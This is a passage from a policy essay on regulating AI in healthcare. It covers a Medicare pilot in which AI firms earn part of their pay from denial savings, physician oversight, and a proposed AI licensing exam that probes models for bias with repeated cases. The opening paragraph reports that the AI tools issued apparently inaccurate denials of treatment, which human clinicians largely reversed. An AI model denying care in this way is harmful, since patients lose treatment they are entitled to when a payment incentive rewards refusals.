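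How AI companies are paid matters. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance and earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies for problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. A payer can evidently check on AI companies when it wants to, although the public learned of these demands only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

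If Medicare cut payments to hospitals that could not produce an AI tool's results by patient group, small rural hospitals would be the first to lose money. It would be fairer to make the developer collect and report those results as a condition of coverage, and to pay hospitals for supplying the data.

### What physician regulation can contribute

The system for regulating doctors does little about unequal care. State boards mostly respond to complaints about individual patients' care, and a disparity is very hard to detect in a single case. A man sent home without a scan cannot know that the same doctor scans richer patients with the same symptoms. An investigator who reviewed his chart might find the decision defensible. Licensing exams can test whether doctors know about disparities, but they don't measure whether doctors treat patients equally.

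Medicine has made more progress by changing the rules that doctors follow than by disciplining them. A national task force replaced the kidney equation, and a specialty society's panel took race out of lung tests. Specialty societies could do similar work for AI by deciding which outcomes a tool should predict and which gaps between groups are unacceptable.

Regulators can also test software in ways they cannot test doctors. A doctor who saw the same case 33 times under different names would soon notice the repetition, but a model can answer each version in a separate session with no memory of the others. An AI licensing examination could include such cases and fail any product that ordered fewer scans for poor patients. The cost algorithm would have passed this test because it did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. To catch that kind of bias, a supervised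 pilot would also have to compare how sick patients in each group were when the tool did or did not select them for help.
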